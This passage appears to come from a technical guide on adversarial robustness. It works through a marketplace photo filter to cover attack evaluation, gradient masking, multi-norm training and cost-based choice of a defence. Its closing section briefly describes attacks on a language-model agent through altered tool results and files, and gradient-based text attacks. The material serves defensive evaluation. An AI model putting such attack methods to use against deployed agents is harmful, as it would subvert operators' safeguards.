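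The likely cause is the disagreement term in the TRADES objective. A model can keep that term low by making its loss surface so jagged that the attack can't find a change to the image that alters the model's output much. In some epochs of a masked run, the model classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones, much as models do after catastrophic overfitting.

To detect this during training, Li and colleagues use the slope of the loss at the point where the attack stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise. A large value means that the attack stopped too early. Whenever the value passes a threshold, they add random noise to the training images. Some runs recovered on their own, so a model that is masked at one epoch can be sound at a later one.

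The marketplace planned to try β at 0.2, 1, 3 and 6. The candidates with low β are the most accurate on ordinary photos but also the most likely to have masked gradients. Having only two labels probably reduces that risk, but nobody has tested this, and running Square Attack against each saved copy on a few hundred photos takes little compute.

### The whole robustness curve

Once the attacks are sound, the tester can use a minimum-norm attack to measure robust accuracy at every budget in one run. The attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. Suppose the smallest changes for five photos are 0 (the model is already wrong), 3/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255.

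Scionis and colleagues measured such curves for 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. They also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, every ImageNet model moved by at least two. They found only one pair that swapped places at an ℓ∞ budget above the standard one, so most of the ℓ∞ reordering probably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy counts for more. A developer who expects weak attackers could easily choose the wrong model from a leaderboard that ranks models at 8/255.

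Scionis and colleagues also built their own sets of attacks. A program started with an empty set and repeatedly added whichever attack, or extra steps for an attack already in the set, gave the largest improvement per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They built the sets using 17 models and tested them on the other 13. The table compares the largest sets, with 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack.

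| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at that budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 models | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The gain under ℓ2 is useful. For one ImageNet model, the new attacks reduced measured robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack is still slightly better and usually needs less compute, since it stops on an image as soon as one attack succeeds. The comparison of whole curves somewhat favours the new sets, because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve and Scionis and colleagues had to draw one through ten points. The new sets contain only gradient attacks, so they can't replace Square Attack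 as a check for gradient masking.

The method can save time when there are many candidates. Because extra queries can only lower a curve, the tester can drop a candidate whose curve after 4,000 queries already lies below a rival's after 12,000, without running its remaining queries. The marketplace can draw similar curves for its other scenarios by plotting the share of listings that get through against the area of the sticker or the strength of the blur. A candidate that passes at a sticker size of 10% but whose performance drops sharply at 12% is a riskier choice than one that declines slowly, because the 10% limit was an estimate.

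These tests depend on attack software that works. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks with a fixed number of queries. AttackBench scores each attack by how closely its curve matches the lowest curve that all the attacks produce together, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, APGD, the search method in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% in one public library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some other attacks crashed or mishandled the labels.

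A tester can catch most of these faults by first attacking a published model with a known accuracy under attack. AutoAttack should give about 44% for the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues. If the software gives 60%, the tester should repair it before trusting its results for the photo filter.

### Attacks absent from training

The tester also has to try changes that were not part of the candidates' training. The easiest to add are changes measured by other norms, such as ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, an attacker could turn four black pixels white, since each pixel has three colour values, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. In training at ℓ∞ 8/255, no value changes by more than about 3% of the scale.

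The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for four of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested. The networks differ in other ways, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows.

| Norm used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 70.9% | 10.3% |
| ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
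| All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

The ℓ∞ model has one of the two highest ℓ∞ scores in the full study, yet it fails on nine images in ten under the ℓ1 attack. However, three ImageNet models trained only on ℓ∞ ranked near the top under every norm tested, so specialisation isn't inevitable.

MultiRobustBench, which Dai and colleagues released in 2023, tests a wider range of attacks. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the benchmark tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 tests per model. Newer models were more robust on average, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. A model can do worse than guessing because an attacker can make it wrong nearly every time, while random guesses are occasionally right. A model can therefore have good average robustness and still fail completely against one kind of attack. The worst case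 depends heavily on the greatest attack strength tested, so it doesn't show that these models would fail against every realistic attacker.

A developer can respond by training on several norms at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) compares three ways to do this. MAX and AVG both compute a separate attack for each norm, but MAX trains only on the most harmful one, while AVG trains on all of them. The paper's own method, MSD, builds a single attack by trying a move suited to each norm at every step and keeping the one that raises the loss most. The results below are for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. An image counts in the last column only if it survived every attack under every norm.

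| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three, MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with training on ℓ∞ alone, MSD triples accuracy against all the attacks together, but lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks by 2.7 points. Compared with training on ℓ2 alone, it lowers clean accuracy by nine points. MAX and AVG multiply the computation needed for attacks by the number of norms, and they were hard to tune. On handwritten digits, most settings produced models that resisted gradient-based attacks but failed against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

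Later tests suggest that the gains are smaller than they first appeared. The "all three" model in the earlier table also comes from Maini and colleagues, and it scored 35.5% under ℓ∞ when tested with AutoAttack, seven points below the lowest ℓ∞ figure they reported for any of their three methods. The later test used a slightly larger budget, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference.

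Talluri's paper also presents Auto-ART, a testing tool that combines more than 50 attacks with quick checks meant to reveal masking before the slow tests begin. On ten leaderboard models, Talluri found that accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below ℓ∞ accuracy. (The abstract gives this as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but in the paper's results that gap is 11.2 points.) The direction agrees with the other studies. The masking check is harder to trust. It has the same name as the measure Li and colleagues used, but it computes the average size of the gradient, so a model with a vanished gradient would pass. It also flagged the fast-trained model from Wong and colleagues, although in Croce and Hein's tests the gradient attacks reduced that model's accuracy to about 43% and Square Attack only to 53%, the opposite of what masking would produce. Talluri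 set the threshold to catch at least 92% of 12 known cases and reports 92% as the detection rate, which is weak evidence of how well the check would work on new cases. The tool may be a convenient way to run many attacks, but it shouldn't be used to decide which candidates to trust.

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with rotated and shifted images, because a program can try every combination without using gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere. With 21 angles and 25 shifts, the marketplace would have 525 versions of each photo. The worst-case measure counts a photo as a failure if any version gets through. The pass mark for simple edits uses a different count, because those sellers have five tries and don't know which version will work. If 2% of a photo's versions pass, five random tries succeed about 10% of the time, while a seller with a copy of the filter would always succeed.

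Natural corruptions such as blur, fog and compression have no attacker, so RobustBench reports the average accuracy over all types and severities. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained models, especially those trained under ℓ2, tend to do significantly better than undefended ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But models trained under ℓ∞ were worse at showing low confidence on pictures outside their classes, which matters to a site where sellers constantly list new kinds of goods. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes and was particularly low for deer under ℓ∞, so the marketplace should report results for each group of goods.

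The held-out printout scenario gives some idea of how a filter will perform against an attack that nobody has thought of, which no list of tests can cover. Dai and colleagues have since proposed retraining models as new attacks appear, with a penalty that helps preserve robustness to the old ones. Talluri notes that this method also does not guarantee robustness to attacks not used in training.

### What the numbers can support

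Suppose a candidate resists an attack on 700 of 1,000 test photos. If the photos are a random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028

The candidate's robust accuracy against this attack is therefore probably between 67.2% and 72.8%. Testing four times as many photos would halve the margin. The same calculation applies to pass marks, such as the sticker scenario's limit of 20% of attacked listings getting through. If 19% of 1,600 test listings get through, the true rate could be as high as 20.9%, so it isn't yet clear that the filter passes. If 18% get through, the true rate is probably no higher than 19.9%, which is within the limit.

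A perfect score also leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If a filter fails on 1% of cases, the chance that it passes 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. No failures in 300 cases therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. The cases must be independent. The marketplace learns much less from 300 photos by ten sellers, all taken on the same ten kitchen tables, than from 300 photos by 300 sellers.

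These margins cover luck in the choice of photos but not weakness in the attack. Suppose one permitted sticker in 10,000 gets a certain knife past the filter. A tester who tries 300 random stickers has only a 3% chance of finding one that works, but a seller who can follow the gradient on a leaked copy of the filter may find one in minutes. Random trials estimate how common the harmful stickers are, and no number that a tester could practically run would show that an attacker can't find one. The tester should therefore treat the measured 70% as a ceiling with a sampling margin around it.

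When comparing two candidates, the marketplace should test both on the same photos and look at the ones where they differ. Suppose filter A resists the attack on 700 of 1,000 photos and filter B on 675. If each had faced a different set of photos, the margin on the 2.5-point difference would be about 4.1 points, and the result would be inconclusive. On the same photos, the results might look like this:

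| | B resists | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 660 | 40 |
| A fails | 15 | 285 |

The 945 photos on which the filters agree don't help determine which is better. Of the 55 on which they disagree, A is right on 40. If the filters were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in a thousand tests. The margin of error on the difference shrinks to about 1.4 points. Each filter needs its own run of the attack, since changes computed against A may not be the worst ones for B.

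The marketplace can use this comparison to identify the better of two finished filters, but not the better training method. In Li and colleagues' comparison, two TRADES models that differed only in their random seed scored about ten points apart under AutoAttack. To attribute a difference to the training method, a team has to train several models with each method.

Choosing the top scorer among many candidates also tends to exaggerate its accuracy. If 20 filters all have a true robust accuracy of 70% and each is tested on its own 1,000 photos, their scores will vary around 70% by chance, and the highest will be about 72.7% on average. A team that reports this top score will overstate the filter's accuracy by about 2.7 points. If all 20 are tested on the same photos, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. The exaggeration grows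 with every extra value of β, saved epoch or mixing weight that the team tries. The marketplace should therefore compare candidates on the tuning photos, choose one, and report only that filter's score on the final-test photos.

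## Choosing the operating point

The marketplace now has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy for each candidate filter. The operating point is the pair of accuracies for the filter it deploys. To weigh one accuracy against the other, the marketplace needs to measure both kinds of error in a common unit, such as money.

### Expected cost and the break-even

If p is the attack share, the expected cost per input is

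(1 − p) × (cost of an ordinary error) × (1 − clean accuracy) + p × (cost of a successful attack) × (1 − robust accuracy)

Suppose a developer replaces one model with a more robust one. The extra ordinary errors cost (1 − p) × (cost of an ordinary error) × (clean accuracy lost), and the blocked attacks save p × (cost of a successful attack) × (robust accuracy gained). Setting the two equal gives the break-even:

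p / (1 − p) × k = (clean accuracy lost) / (robust accuracy gained)

Here k is the cost ratio, the number of ordinary errors that do as much harm as one successful attack. The more robust model is worth having only when the left side is larger. Solving for p gives the attack share at which the choice flips:

p = lost / (lost + k × gained)

### The photo filter

Suppose a new audit estimates the marketplace's attack share at 0.5%, half the first estimate. A prohibited listing that goes live still costs $50, and a wrongly flagged photo still costs $1. If 3% of ordinary errors are missed prohibited goods and the rest are wrong flags, an ordinary error costs about $2.50 on average, so a successful attack, at $50, costs as much as about 20 ordinary errors. The table compares three illustrative filters, with costs in ordinary errors per photo.

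| Filter | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost of ordinary errors | Cost of attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 0% | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| Middle | 93% | 50% | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.120 |
| Most robust | 88% | 60% | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.159 |

The middle filter is the cheapest. With 100,000 photos a day, it costs about $5,000 a day less than the undefended one. The most robust filter costs more than the undefended one. It stops 50 more attacks a day than the middle filter, which saves as much as avoiding 1,000 ordinary errors, but it makes nearly 5,000 more ordinary errors.

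The middle filter has 3 points less clean accuracy than the undefended one and 50 points more robust accuracy, so it is the better choice when the attack share p is above 3 / (3 + 20 × 50), or about 0.3%. The most robust filter loses another 5 points of clean accuracy and gains only 10 more points of robust accuracy, so it is better than the middle filter only when p is above about 2.4%. The middle filter is therefore the best choice for any attack share between 0.3% and 2.4%, including the marketplace's original estimate of 1%.

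Some candidates are never the best choice, whatever the attack share. A filter with 93% clean accuracy would need more than 22.5% robust accuracy to lie above the straight line between the other two filters. Below that line, one of the other two is always better. The marketplace can discard such candidates without knowing anything about its attackers.

The costs are guesses too, so the marketplace should check how wrong they can be. At an attack share of 0.5%, the middle filter beats the undefended one if a successful attack costs more than about 12 times as much as an ordinary error, and it beats the most robust one if an attack costs less than about 100 times as much. The estimate of the attack share, p, is less certain. If staff audit 3,000 random listings and find 15 attacks, p is probably between 0.25% and 0.75%, a range that includes 0.3%, where the best choice of filter changes. Auditing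 12,000 listings and finding 60 attacks would narrow the range to about 0.37–0.63%, which is enough to justify the middle filter.

### Published thresholds

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) derived the same break-even point from a game between an attacker and a defender, assuming all errors count equally (k = 1). Using CIFAR-10 results from Mądry and colleagues, they calculated that the undefended network is the better choice if fewer than about 17% of inputs are adversarial.

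The published accuracies give a slightly lower figure. Adversarial training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD by 42.3 points, so the threshold is 7.9 / (7.9 + 42.3), or 15.7%. A threshold of 17% would correspond to a gain in robust accuracy of about 38.6 points.

Robust models have improved since, and the threshold has fallen with them. The last three rows use AutoAttack results from the RobustBench leaderboard.

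| Robust model | Compared with | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Threshold, k = 1 | Threshold, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, under PGD | Same network, ordinary training | 7.9 | 42.3 | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Leaderboard's undefended model | 7.6 | 44.0 | 14.8% | 0.9% |
| Top entry, April 2026 | Leaderboard's undefended model | 1.1 | 73.7 | 1.5% | 0.07% |
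| Top entry, April 2026 | Best undefended model anywhere | 5.8 | 73.7 | 7.3% | 0.4% |

The 17% figure therefore describes one early model with equal error costs and is not a general rule. The last two rows also show that the result depends heavily on which undefended model is used for comparison. A developer who could deploy the best undefended model should compare the robust model with that one, even though part of the gap between them comes from architecture.

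The same analysis shows why a mild defence is often the best choice. Samsinger and colleagues applied it to "free" adversarial training. The undefended network was best below an attack share of about 10%. A network trained with two repeats of each batch was best between about 10% and 30%, and one trained with eight repeats was best above 30%. The networks trained with four and ten repeats were never best.

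### The case against robust models

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should not build robust models. In the paper's example, an undefended model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks. If all errors cost the same, a robust model is worth building only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

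According to their text, the robust model stops every attack, but in their equation, attacks on it succeed at its ordinary error rate. Both assumptions make robust accuracy about as high as clean accuracy, and even the best CIFAR-10 models don't come close to that. Assuming 50% robust accuracy instead raises the clean accuracy that the robust model needs to be the better choice. The table lists these minimum clean accuracies.

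| Robust accuracy | Attack costs 1 ordinary error | Attack costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as clean accuracy | 94.05% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.9% |

Correcting the assumption about robust models therefore strengthens the argument against them, but only slightly when errors cost the same. The relative cost of errors matters far more. Raff and colleagues recognise that attacks can cost orders of magnitude more than ordinary errors. For example, a fraudster who obtains a loan may move the money out of reach, while an honest customer who receives one by mistake may return it.

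They also assume that every attack on an undefended model succeeds, which favours robust models. They cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. At a 33% success rate, the marketplace's undefended filter would cost 0.073 per photo, less than the middle filter, which would cost at least 0.077 even if attacked photos fooled it no more often than ordinary ones.

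But a seller has five tries. If each succeeds independently with a probability of 33%, at least one gets through 86% of the time, and the undefended filter's cost is 0.126. If the middle filter still stops half of all attacked listings over five tries, its cost is lower, at 0.120. The robust accuracy in the cost formula should therefore be measured against the attackers the marketplace expects, with the number of tries they will have, because a single-try score may hide the benefit of a defence and a white-box score from a leaderboard may exaggerate it.

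Robust training also takes more computation than ordinary training. Raff and colleagues estimate 100 to more than 1,000 times as much, far above the roughly eight times needed for seven-step PGD. The extra computation is unlikely to determine the choice for a filter that saves $5,000 a day, but it could for a model that makes a few hundred predictions a month.

Much of the paper is about lowering p by other means. A company can require a credit card before it accepts inputs, add hand-written rules, or retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also audit random predictions, which puts an upper limit on p. In one case, criminals used deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face checks and committed $77 million of invoice fraud. As a remedy, Raff and colleagues suggest in-person registration and a cryptographic key.

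Raff and colleagues do see a need for robust models in governments, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. One example is the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers extracted strings of text that its detector treated as signs of harmless software and added them to malware, which then got past the detector. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, so the vendor could do little to restrict access. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies.

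Their argument is a persuasive warning against defending by default. It is weaker as a claim about most companies, because they judged the attack shares behind it ("low", "medium" or "approximately zero") themselves rather than measuring them.

### When attackers respond

The break-even calculation assumes that the attack share p is fixed, but a weak filter attracts more attacks. Suppose the marketplace measures an attack share of 0.2% and keeps the undefended filter, which is the right choice at that share. Sellers then discover a sticker that always gets past it and tell each other. If the share rises to 1%, the undefended filter costs 0.240 per photo, compared with 0.169 for the middle one. The marketplace should therefore estimate a separate attack share for each candidate filter and use it in the formula for that filter.

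Samsinger and colleagues' game gives one way to do this. An attack pays if its chance of success is greater than

(cost of an attempt + loss if it fails) / (gain if it succeeds + loss if it fails)

When attempts are cheap and failure goes unpunished, a rational attacker always attacks. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the defender should then plan for the largest share of inputs that attackers could control.

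Suppose a seller gains $30 from a prohibited listing, spends $1 on altering the photo, and loses $20 if the filter rejects it, because the account closes. An attack pays on average if its chance of success is above (20 + 1)/(30 + 20), or 42%. Attacks succeed 100% of the time against the undefended filter, 50% against the middle one and 40% against the most robust one, so only the most robust filter would deter these sellers. Its cost would then be 0.120 per photo, which equals the middle filter's cost at an attack share of 0.5% and is much lower than the middle filter's cost at 1%.

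A cheaper option for the marketplace is to raise the deposit that rejected sellers lose from $20 to $30. An attack would then be profitable only if its chance of success exceeded 52%, so the middle filter would be enough to deter attackers. With no attacks, the middle filter costs 0.070 per photo, far less than any of the three filters costs at the current attack share. Honest sellers would need a quick way to recover their deposits when the filter wrongly flags their photos.

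Real sellers don't all calculate like this, and some will attack at a loss. Deterrence also may not last, because if attacks stop and the marketplace goes back to the undefended filter to save money, attackers have a reason to return. In such cases, the game's only stable outcome can be for both sides to choose at random in fixed proportions. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that anyone would reach that outcome in practice, since a small change by either side upsets it.

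### Combining several scenarios

The marketplace wrote several attack scenarios, and a candidate can do well in one and badly in another. The most direct way to combine the scenarios is a weighted average, which multiplies each scenario's failure rate by its share of listings and its cost, then adds the results. This extends the cost formula to more than two kinds of input.

A filter can fail one scenario completely and still have a good average. Attacks with the downloaded evasion tool make up 0.1% of listings, or 100 a day. A filter that just meets the 20% pass mark lets 20 of them through. One that lets all 100 through costs an extra $4,000 a day, but it would offset that by wrongly flagging 4,000 fewer photos a day. The leaked-model scenario's share of listings is close to zero, so its result hardly affects the average. Pass marks rule out any candidate that fails a scenario, whatever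 its average.

The filter with the lowest cost under the formula may still let through more prohibited listings than staff can remove. At an attack share of 0.5%, the middle filter has the lowest cost, but it lets through 250 attacked listings and about 210 unaltered photos of prohibited goods a day, and staff can remove only 250 in total. The other two filters let through even more, so none of the three is good enough.

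One remedy is to change the filter's threshold for flagging a photo. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) studies models that choose the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely one. With two labels, this only moves the threshold. Failing to flag prohibited goods costs $50 and a wrong flag costs $1, so the marketplace should flag any photo whose probability of being prohibited is above 1/51, or about 2%.

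Suppose lowering the middle filter's threshold cuts missed listings from 460 to 250 a day and adds 4,000 wrong flags. The marketplace would save about $10,500 a day and spend $4,000. It would exceed its limits on wrong flags by even more, so it would have to hire staff and loosen those limits, but the savings would be greater than the cost of hiring. The marketplace should choose the middle filter, adjust its threshold on the tuning photos, and only then run the final test, including the held-out printout scenario.

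When the attack share is uncertain, the marketplace can treat different shares as scenarios. The table gives the cost per photo in a quiet period, at the expected share and during a surge.

| Filter | No attacks | 0.5% | 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.639 | 0.282 |
| Middle | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.030 |
| Most robust | 0.120 | 0.159 | 0.356 | 0.080 |

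If the three cases have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the average attack share is 0.5%, and the average costs equal those in the middle column. Cost rises linearly with p, so the average cost depends only on the average attack share.

The worst-case rule picks the filter whose highest cost is lowest. Here that is the most robust filter, which is slightly cheaper in a surge but would cost about $10,000 a day more than the middle filter at the expected share. The choice also depends heavily on which cases the marketplace lists. If the surge were 2% rather than 3%, the rule would pick the middle filter.

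Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice for that case, and the rule picks the filter whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks the middle filter, whose largest regret is 0.030. The rule suits a developer who can't assign probabilities to the cases but doesn't want protection against an unlikely case to make results much worse in the others.

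In Hartnett and colleagues' experiments on real data, the rules led to different choices. They attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network, treating 100 of its classes as "sensitive". Mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one carried a penalty of 200, while other errors carried penalties of 1 to 5. On unaltered images, choosing the label with the lowest expected penalty lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 61.2%, but cut the average penalty from 6.47 to 2.38. They also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The table shows the average penalties under six attacks.

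| How the model chooses a label | Average over attacks | Worst attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | 10.28 | 13.97 | 10.58 |
| Lowest expected cost, uncalibrated | 3.26 | 4.16 | 0.77 |
| Lowest expected cost, calibrated | 3.28 | 3.39 | 0.27 |

The uncalibrated version has a slightly better plain average, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. The calibrated version does better on both the worst case and minimax regret. In this experiment, the same attack is the most effective against every version, so the worst case is also the likely one, and calibration is the better choice.

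### Rejecting suspicious inputs

A system can also pass an input to a person instead of answering. The marketplace's filter already works this way, since staff examine every flagged photo. Other systems need a separate rejection threshold, which adds another setting to the operating point. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector that looks for unusual inconsistencies between a network's layers. An ordinary image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly and the detector lets it through. An attacked image counts as correct if the detector catches it or the network classifies it correctly. The table gives results for an undefended CIFAR-10 network against one-step FGSM attacks at 8/255. The last three columns give overall accuracy for three different shares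 of attacked images.

| False alarms | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.5% | 25.8% | 91.8% | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

If the attack share is at most 1%, Yun and colleagues' method selects the threshold with 1% false alarms. That is the best of their thresholds, but using no detector is slightly better. By the break-even formula, using the detector becomes worthwhile at an attack share of about 1.6%.

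If the attack share is unknown, the lowest possible overall accuracy is the lower of clean and robust accuracy. This minimum is 84.6% at a 10% false-alarm rate and 88.5% at 5%, so a developer who wants the best guarantee should choose 5%. The paper's method picks 10% because it maximises the product of the two accuracies, which is a lower bound on overall accuracy but not the tightest one.

These calculations give false alarms and wrong answers equal weight. A lower threshold makes sense when a person can easily check rejected inputs, because false alarms then do less harm. They may do more harm if a rejection stops a car or blocks a payment.

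The choice also depends on whether attackers know about the detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, robust accuracy was 99.3% under ordinary PGD, but only 21–23% when the attack also tried to keep the detector's score low. Against this second attack, about 15% of inputs must be attacks before the detector is worth using, up from about 4%. Adding the detector to an adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy against the same kind of attack to about 93%. This result is promising, but Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on the detector as future work.

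Rejection thresholds can also fail without an attacker. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate produced a rate of 35% on images with added noise and 79% on pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold using the altered images brought the rate back to about 5%. If the marketplace used such a detector and changed how it compresses photos, the detector could send most of a day's listings to staff for review.

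### Tests of the whole task

The cost formula assumes that each ordinary error does the same harm. In a robot, one wrong decision may have no effect while another causes a crash, so accuracy can be a poor guide to performance.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network reads the person's gestures from a camera and switches the robot on or off. They trained this network at three budgets, measured in steps on the 0-to-255 scale. In seven scenarios, they counted the misread gestures that changed the robot's mode.

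| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

The first 5.6 points of lost accuracy did no measurable harm, though with so few errors the test could easily have missed a small effect. The next 21 points led to nine times as many misread gestures.

A second network steers the robot using a laser scanner. Lechner and colleagues used a generalised form of adversarial training that guarantees, for a defined set of scans, that the network will never drive forward when the scanner shows an object within 20 centimetres. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, while networks with increasingly strict guarantees completed five, four and none. The networks that completed five and four failed while driving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covers. However, an attacker can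 alter the scan so that the ordinary network drives toward a large object 10 centimetres away.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, trained 456 models on three tasks to test whether newer methods had changed the tradeoff. In a driving simulator, most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. No network trained against large perturbations drove safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which were absent from the training data. Larger networks and transformers performed better under adversarial training, but ordinarily trained networks drove best overall.

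These are the strongest results against adversarial training in this section, because they measure what the user cares about. But the robot scenarios and the simulated drives contained no attacker, so they measure performance only at p = 0, where the formula also favours an undefended model whenever adversarial training lowers accuracy. They show that losing accuracy on clean inputs can be much more harmful than the accuracy figures suggest, but not how frequent attacks would have to be to justify that loss.

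The gesture task in the 2022 study gives a rough estimate of when a robust network is the better choice. The best ordinary network had 94.1% clean accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy. A large transformer, trained with changes to its weights as well as its inputs, had 88.9% clean accuracy and 89.7% robust accuracy. If an error caused by an attack is as harmful as an ordinary error, the robust network is better when more than about 5.5% of inputs are attacked. If it is 20 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. The true thresholds are probably higher, because the attack in the test was fairly weak. Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training still wasn't worth the loss of accuracy. That seems right for a robot in a private warehouse, but a robot that strangers can approach might need the robust network.

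The marketplace can test the middle filter on its whole task by running it alongside the current one for a few weeks, without letting it block anything. Staff would count the prohibited listings it would have stopped and the honest sellers it would have delayed. If the wrong flags fall mostly on a few sellers who then leave the site, an ordinary error costs more than $2.50, and the marketplace should recalculate.

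### When to choose again

An operating point is right only for the attack share, costs and accuracies used to choose it. The marketplace should record the attack shares and cost ratios at which its choice would change, and regularly check whether current values have crossed any of these thresholds.

New attacks can also change which filter is best. At an attack share of 0.5%, the middle filter beats the undefended one only while its robust accuracy stays above about 30%. It could fall below that, since a stronger attack halved the measured robustness of the dummy-class defence described earlier. The marketplace should therefore rerun its tests when someone publishes an attack on a similar defence, and immediately if the filter's weights leak.

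Changes on the marketplace's side, such as a new category of goods, a different camera app or new compression software, can also lower clean accuracy or make a rejection threshold unsuitable. A retrained model needs its own tests even if the settings are the same.

Raff and colleagues point out that the balance also shifts over time. As a company closes off the easier ways to cheat it, attacking the model becomes the easiest way left. If the marketplace makes fake accounts harder to open, the attack share may fall at first, but the sellers who remain will have more reason to study the filter.

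## Adversarial training of language models and agents

Suppose the marketplace adds a second system, an agent that uses a language model to take actions through software tools as well as produce text. It reads listings, emails and buyers' complaints, and it can answer messages, issue refunds and take listings down. Sellers will attack it with words instead of altered photos. The min-max objective still describes the training, but the permitted changes, the search for attacks and the measure of failure are different.

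### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can change a pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 without anyone noticing, but can change text only by adding, deleting or replacing words. Deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so even a small norm budget can't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Threat models for text therefore usually limit where the attacker can write, much as the sticker scenario let a seller use any colours within a fixed area. For example, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of its automated attacker, lets the attacker change one tool result or a few unprotected files.

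Gradients are also harder to use. A language model converts each word or part of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers. The changed embedding usually matches no real word, so the attack program has to test many substitutions. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest attacks of this kind take about one minute of graphics-processor time per example.

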